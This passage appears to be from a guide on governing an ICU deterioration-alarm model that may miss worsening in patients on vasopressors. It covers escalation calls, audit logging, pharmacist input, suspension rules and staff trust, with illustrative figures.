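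A nurse calling the doctor should start with the trend: "His pressure is 68, but norepinephrine has gone from 0.08 to 0.22 in four hours and lactate from 2.1 to 3.8." If she starts with the model's score of 0.12, the doctor may decide another patient is more urgent.

The team first checks that the drug is reaching the patient, because a leaking line or a wrongly programmed pump can also explain a rising dose. The pharmacist checks the concentration in the syringe and looks for other drugs that could raise lactate, such as epinephrine. The doctor then looks for bleeding, a failing heart, a need for fluid and an undrained source of infection, and checks that the antibiotic suits the likely infection.

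For septic shock, the Surviving Sepsis Campaign's 2021 guidelines suggest using lactate to guide resuscitation. They also suggest adding vasopressin if norepinephrine alone does not maintain blood pressure. The panel usually added it when the norepinephrine dose was 0.25 to 0.5 µg/kg/min, and this patient is close to that range. A unit should take such doses from the newest edition of the guidelines, not from the alarm.

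Nobody at the bedside has to explain why the score fell. If norepinephrine had instead stayed at 0.08 and lactate had dropped to 1.6, the same fall in the score would have agreed with the other signs, and the doctor could have begun to reduce support because of those signs.

### Logging and reviewing missed events

If this man has a cardiac arrest at 07:00, an ordinary audit with an eight-hour window counts him as a success, because the alarm sounded at 02:00. The log should therefore also record whether the score was above or below the threshold when he was getting worse. For each event, the unit needs:

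- the time of the event and of the first staff response
- every score in the previous 12 hours, with alarms and mutes
- the drugs running at each score, with doses, boluses and changes
- the times at which staff gave, charted and stored each drug
- lactate, urine output, mental state and inspired oxygen over the same period
- whether anyone remembers being reassured by the low score or the silence

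The record cannot supply the last item, so a reviewer should ask the nurse and doctor within a few days, and without blame.

The unit should log the events the alarm caught as well as those it missed. If almost every event in the unit happens in patients on norepinephrine, ten missed events in such patients are weak evidence that the drug is linked to the misses.

A pharmacist can find details in the drug record that a doctor or analyst may overlook, such as a bolus given during a procedure, a long-acting beta-blocker taken at home or paracetamol given shortly before each temperature reading. The pharmacist also knows when prescribing is about to change. If a shortage forces the unit to replace norepinephrine with another vasopressor, the pharmacist should tell the AI committee before the switch, because the model's training data may not include patients treated this way.

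For each missed event, the reviewers choose one of four conclusions: a drug probably changed the readings, a drug entry or order probably changed the score, the miss had another cause, or they cannot tell. The patient being on a drug is not enough to support either of the first two; reviewers need further evidence, such as a rerun of the record with only the order changed. "Cannot tell" will probably be a common answer, and reviewers who never choose it are likely to be overconfident.

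### Who may suspend the alarm

The shift leader or duty consultant should be able to suspend the alarm at once if its data feed fails, for example when infusion doses stop arriving or arrive in the wrong units. They should also be able to suspend it after a serious event in which staff appear to have relied on the alarm not sounding. Requiring a committee meeting first could leave a faulty alarm running over a weekend.

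The AI committee decides on longer suspensions, using a rule it has set in advance. Suppose the committee approved the alarm on the basis of 50% sensitivity in patients on vasopressors, and agreed to suspend it for these patients if it catches two or fewer of their next 12 events. The chance of suspension is about 2% if the true sensitivity is still 50%, and 56% if it has fallen to 20%. Waiting for more events would make the rule more reliable, but would expose more patients to a possibly less sensitive alarm in the meantime. Repeating the test on each new batch of events also increases the chance of a false suspension.

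The committee can suspend the alarm only for treated patients if the alarm still works for others. The screen and the handover sheet should show that the alarm is off and for which patients. Otherwise, staff may take its silence as reassurance. The corrected version should run silently until the committee has enough evidence that the fault is gone. The hospital's safety officer should report any suspected injury to the vendor and check whether device-reporting rules apply.

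### Time and trust

ICU staff may object that they have no time for this, and some of the work is unsuitable for them. According to National Law Review, developers told ONC that most clinical users did not engage with the disclosures about decision-support tools. That is a reason to give the paperwork to a committee, which can summarize it in one line for bedside staff, such as "may miss deterioration in patients on vasopressors".

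The bedside checks add less work than they appear to, because nurses already record doses and urine output. If eight patients in a unit are on vasopressors and comparing doses takes a minute per patient every four hours, the checks take 48 minutes a day for the whole unit. Reviewing 40 missed events a year at 20 minutes each takes each of the three reviewers about 13 hours, and logging the caught events adds more time. These figures are guesses, and a silent trial would take much more work. But a hospital without time to check whether its alarm misses treated patients should not ask staff to rely on it for those patients.

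The other objection is that teaching staff to distrust the alarm will make them ignore it when it is right. This is a real danger. In the invented audit of 100 events, the alarm caught 60 and missed 28 in patients on vasopressors. If the independent checks find half of those 28, staff will catch 14 more events. But if a general warning about the alarm leads them to ignore a quarter of its 60 correct alerts, they will miss 15 events they would otherwise have caught.

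The warning should therefore apply only to low scores, falling scores and the absence of alarms in treated patients. Staff should still respond promptly when the alarm sounds, even after treatment has begun. In treated patients, they should look for new information instead of taking the alarm as confirmation. The hospital can measure how quickly staff respond to correct alerts before and after the training. If responses slow down, it should change the training before more alerts go unanswered.
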